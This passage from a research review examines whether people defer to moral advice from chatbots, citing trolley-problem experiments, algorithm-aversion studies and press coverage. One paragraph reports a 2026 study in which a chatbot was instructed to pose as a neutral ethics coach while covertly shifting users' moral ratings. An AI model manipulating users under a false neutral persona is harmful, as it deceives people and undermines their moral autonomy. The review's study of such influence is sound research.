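| How far should AI systems be held responsible for the information they share? | 3.52 |

Most raters preferred GPT-4's passages overall, but as a group they were still reluctant to ask an AI for moral advice. The article does not report whether the raters who liked GPT-4's passages most were also the most willing to ask.

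This reluctance may not hold for people who use chatbots more. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 758 people, nearly all university students in Malaysia. About three quarters used chatbots at least a few times a week, and 54% used them for personal advice. Only about a fifth were confident or very confident in chatbots, so many people may use one for advice without trusting it much.

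### Advice from a named chatbot

An experiment that Aharoni and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring reliance. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. When they reworded the question, ChatGPT argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and they kept three answers on each side.

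They then recruited 1,851 US residents, each of whom read one of these answers and judged one version of the trolley problem. The "switch" version involves saving five people by diverting a runaway trolley toward one person, and the "bridge" version involves saving them by pushing a stranger onto the track. Some participants learned that ChatGPT had written the advice, while others read that it came from a moral advisor.

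The advice influenced judgments in both versions, even when people knew it came from ChatGPT. Participants also underestimated its influence. Eighty percent said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but the judgments they believed they would have made still differed depending on which advice they had read.

The same researchers ran a follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), to see whether ChatGPT's arguments were what persuaded people. They used only the bridge version, and some of the answers gave ChatGPT's recommendation without its argument. The table shows the share of participants in each experiment who thought it was right to push the stranger.

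| Experiment | Named source | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, with argument | Moral advisor | 72% | 17% |
| 2023, with argument | ChatGPT | 63% | 25% |
| Follow-up, with argument | Moral advisor | 75% | 18% |
| Follow-up, with argument | ChatGPT | 70% | 27% |
| Follow-up, without argument | Moral advisor | 78% | 19% |
| Follow-up, without argument | ChatGPT | 77% | 23% |

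Krügel and colleagues (2023) describe the advice as having almost the same effect whether or not people knew it came from ChatGPT, which somewhat overstates the similarity in the bridge version. There, the two kinds of advice produced judgments 55 points apart when attributed to a moral advisor and 38 points apart when attributed to ChatGPT, though the difference between these gaps narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Naming ChatGPT may therefore have weakened the advice somewhat, but it still had a large effect.

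As planned, the researchers in the 2023 experiment analyzed only the 767 people (41%) who could afterward correctly identify both the advice and its source. The results therefore describe people who took in the advice and may overstate its effect on everyone who saw it. Every participant also received advice, so the experiment cannot show what these people would have thought without any. Earlier research had found that most people oppose pushing the stranger, which suggests that much of the effect came from the advice to push.

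Other studies suggest that the influence of moral advice depends on what it recommends. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff gave people advice on nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, and found that AI and human advice had comparable influence. Advice to follow moral rules reliably moved people's choices, but utilitarian advice, which favors the best overall outcome, had little effect. This is at odds with the bridge results, where most people who read utilitarian advice agreed with it. Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found that people's willingness to act on an AI's moral verdicts depended on their existing beliefs and how positive they were about AI.

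People can also instruct chatbots to influence users. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to present itself as a neutral ethics coach while subtly raising users' low ratings of an immoral event and lowering high ones, without revealing this aim. Such an experiment is better evidence of the potential for manipulation than of what happens when people ask for ordinary advice.

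### Choosing between a human and an AI

People who would be influenced by a chatbot's advice may still avoid asking for it. Algorithm aversion means discounting advice because it comes from a machine. Meincke and colleagues tested for it with 642 people and 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist. Each person saw five dilemmas under one of three conditions:

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Chose AI |
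|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI | 27.4% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, with sources named | Which advice was more useful | 46.8% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, with sources hidden | Which advice was more useful | 53.7% |

The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% suggests that people became more open to AI advice once they saw how good it was, but the question also changed, as the researchers acknowledge. People chose an advisor in the first condition and compared finished texts in the other two. Someone could find ChatGPT's answer more useful and still prefer to take a personal problem to a human expert. The 27.4% figure also needn't reflect prejudice, since it is reasonable to choose an expert over a chatbot before seeing advice from either.

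The second and third conditions can be compared more cleanly because they used the same question and advice. Naming the sources reduced the share choosing AI by about seven percentage points, which is a fair measure of algorithm aversion in this experiment. The abstract uses the term more loosely when it describes aversion as falling to 46.3% with the source hidden, since people who didn't know which advice came from an AI could not have rejected it for coming from one.

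In four of the 20 dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after reading its answer. These dilemmas tended to be less emotional, such as whether to move beach gear that someone had left unattended. The human expert gave clear instructions for them, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

A pilot study tested whether people with more relevant training would be more critical of AI advice. Its participants were 17 ethics experts, 69 MBA students at the Wharton School and 100 people recruited online, none of whom knew which advice came from GPT-4. When asked to choose between GPT-4's advice and a human's, the online participants preferred GPT-4's 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the MBA students 51.3%. Only the online participants' preference was statistically significant. Only 11 of the experts made these direct choices, so the pilot provides little evidence about the effect of expertise.

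These results complicate the use of disclosure as a safeguard. Meincke and colleagues suggest that organizations could let people consider the arguments before telling them which came from an AI, though they recognize that this raises questions about manipulation. They want to help people accept good advice, so a label that makes people more cautious is an obstacle for them, but it helps with Aharoni and colleagues' worry that people will accept bad advice. The label has a limited effect in either case, since nearly half of the choices still favored AI with the label present.

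Krügel and colleagues also conclude that disclosure is not enough. They suggest designing chatbots to decline moral questions, or ideally to give arguments on both sides. By the time of their follow-up, ChatGPT recognized the trolley problem and no longer recommended either choice. They point out that everyday moral questions are harder to recognize, so they also recommend teaching people about the limits of AI and encouraging them to ask for counterarguments.

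### Whether people weigh the reasons

Being influenced by advice is not always bad. A person may change their mind because the advice contains a good reason, which is what moral discussion is for. The 2024 warning is about people who accept the conclusion without such a reason.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to separate the two in three experiments with people in the UK. They used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote advice for each side.

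In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that supposedly came from either ChatGPT or a human with a PhD in philosophy. Advice to be selfish led to more selfish answers than advice to be generous. The supposed source made no significant difference to their answers, but participants rated the human as more reliable.

The second experiment, with 490 people, tested whether a bad record would make an advisor less persuasive. Participants answered one of the dilemmas, then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI for help with other problems. The researchers had told the chatbot to give useless answers to about half of them. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants then saw AdviceAI's supposed advice on the original dilemma and answered again. The advice still shifted their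 answers, and the team found no evidence that AdviceAI's earlier performance affected the size of the shift.

In the third experiment, all 663 participants received advice to take the selfish option, but the reasons varied. Some people got plausible reasons, some got a neutral description of the dilemma instead of reasons, and some got absurd reasons, such as that an underpriced laptop might become sentient and feel unappreciated. Plausible reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons. Advice without reasons moved answers about seven points toward selfishness on a 100-point scale, while advice with absurd reasons moved them about seven points in the opposite direction.

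Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough, unless something is obviously wrong with it. This fits the trolley follow-up, in which removing ChatGPT's argument also made no significant difference. But neither result proves that people ignored the reasons they were given. In the laptop case, the supposedly neutral description repeated that the laptop could sell for $300, which is the main reason for breaking the promise. Participants could have supplied the rest of the argument themselves.

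If the conclusion is right, the danger that Aharoni and colleagues describe is real, but high ratings for virtue and trustworthiness don't reliably indicate it. People in these experiments followed advice from advisors they rated poorly. Being rated above the students might therefore add little to GPT-4's influence, and a chatbot that writes less impressively about morality could mislead people almost as easily.

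Following advice may lead people to rate it more highly. In the trolley follow-up, people who followed the advice rated the same text as more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT than when they thought it came from a moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people were justifying a choice they had already made. That cannot explain the 2024 ratings, because those raters had not followed any advice.

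### How others have described the study

Some of the looser descriptions of the 2024 study have a basis in the paper. Its abstract says that raters judged the AI's moral reasoning superior "along almost all dimensions", although GPT-4 clearly led on only seven of the ten.

Some accounts of the study are accurate. Reynolds (2024), in *AI's moral musings seem more convincing than humans'*, an article for the British Psychological Society, reports that around 80% of participants identified the AI's text more than half the time. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* reports that people rated an AI's reasoning as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than humans', and cautions that people do not always recognize good advice.

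Other accounts overstate the result. Georgia State University said in a press release that humans rate AI as more "moral" than other people. The raters did score GPT-4's passages slightly higher on virtue, but they didn't know they were rating an AI. When the team asked them directly, they thought it rather unlikely that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence.

Two later descriptions of the human writers also make GPT-4's competition sound stronger than it was. Meincke and colleagues call the writers "undergraduate philosophy students", which suggests more training than an introductory philosophy course provides. Aharoni described them to Dolan as "college-educated adults", although they were still undergraduates.

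Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite the study to support the larger claim that training methods have made "at least a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning a solved problem". The 2024 ratings cannot support this, because they measured how good the passages seemed to ordinary people. Zhu and Lazar's own experiment is more relevant. They asked language models to list what a good analysis of a moral dilemma should cover, and compared the lists with ones philosophers had written. Three leading models captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' content, according to an automated judge.

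Liew and colleagues write that Moral Turing Test studies suggest that sophisticated language and structure may affect how intelligent language models seem to people. This is plausible, but the 2024 study did not examine why its raters considered GPT-4 more intelligent. The raters did mention word choice, but in explaining how they had identified the computer.

Two accounts of the study are mistaken. One, by Dolan, says participants distinguished the AI's responses "in about 80% of cases", but the correct figure is about 71%. Dolan mistakenly used the share of raters who were right more than half the time.

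*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) attributes the raters' success to the "lower emotional engagement" of GPT-4's answers. Many raters did give this kind of explanation, but only after learning that a computer was involved, and more of them cited word choice and length. In the blind rating, their scores for how emotional the passages were did not differ significantly between the two sets.
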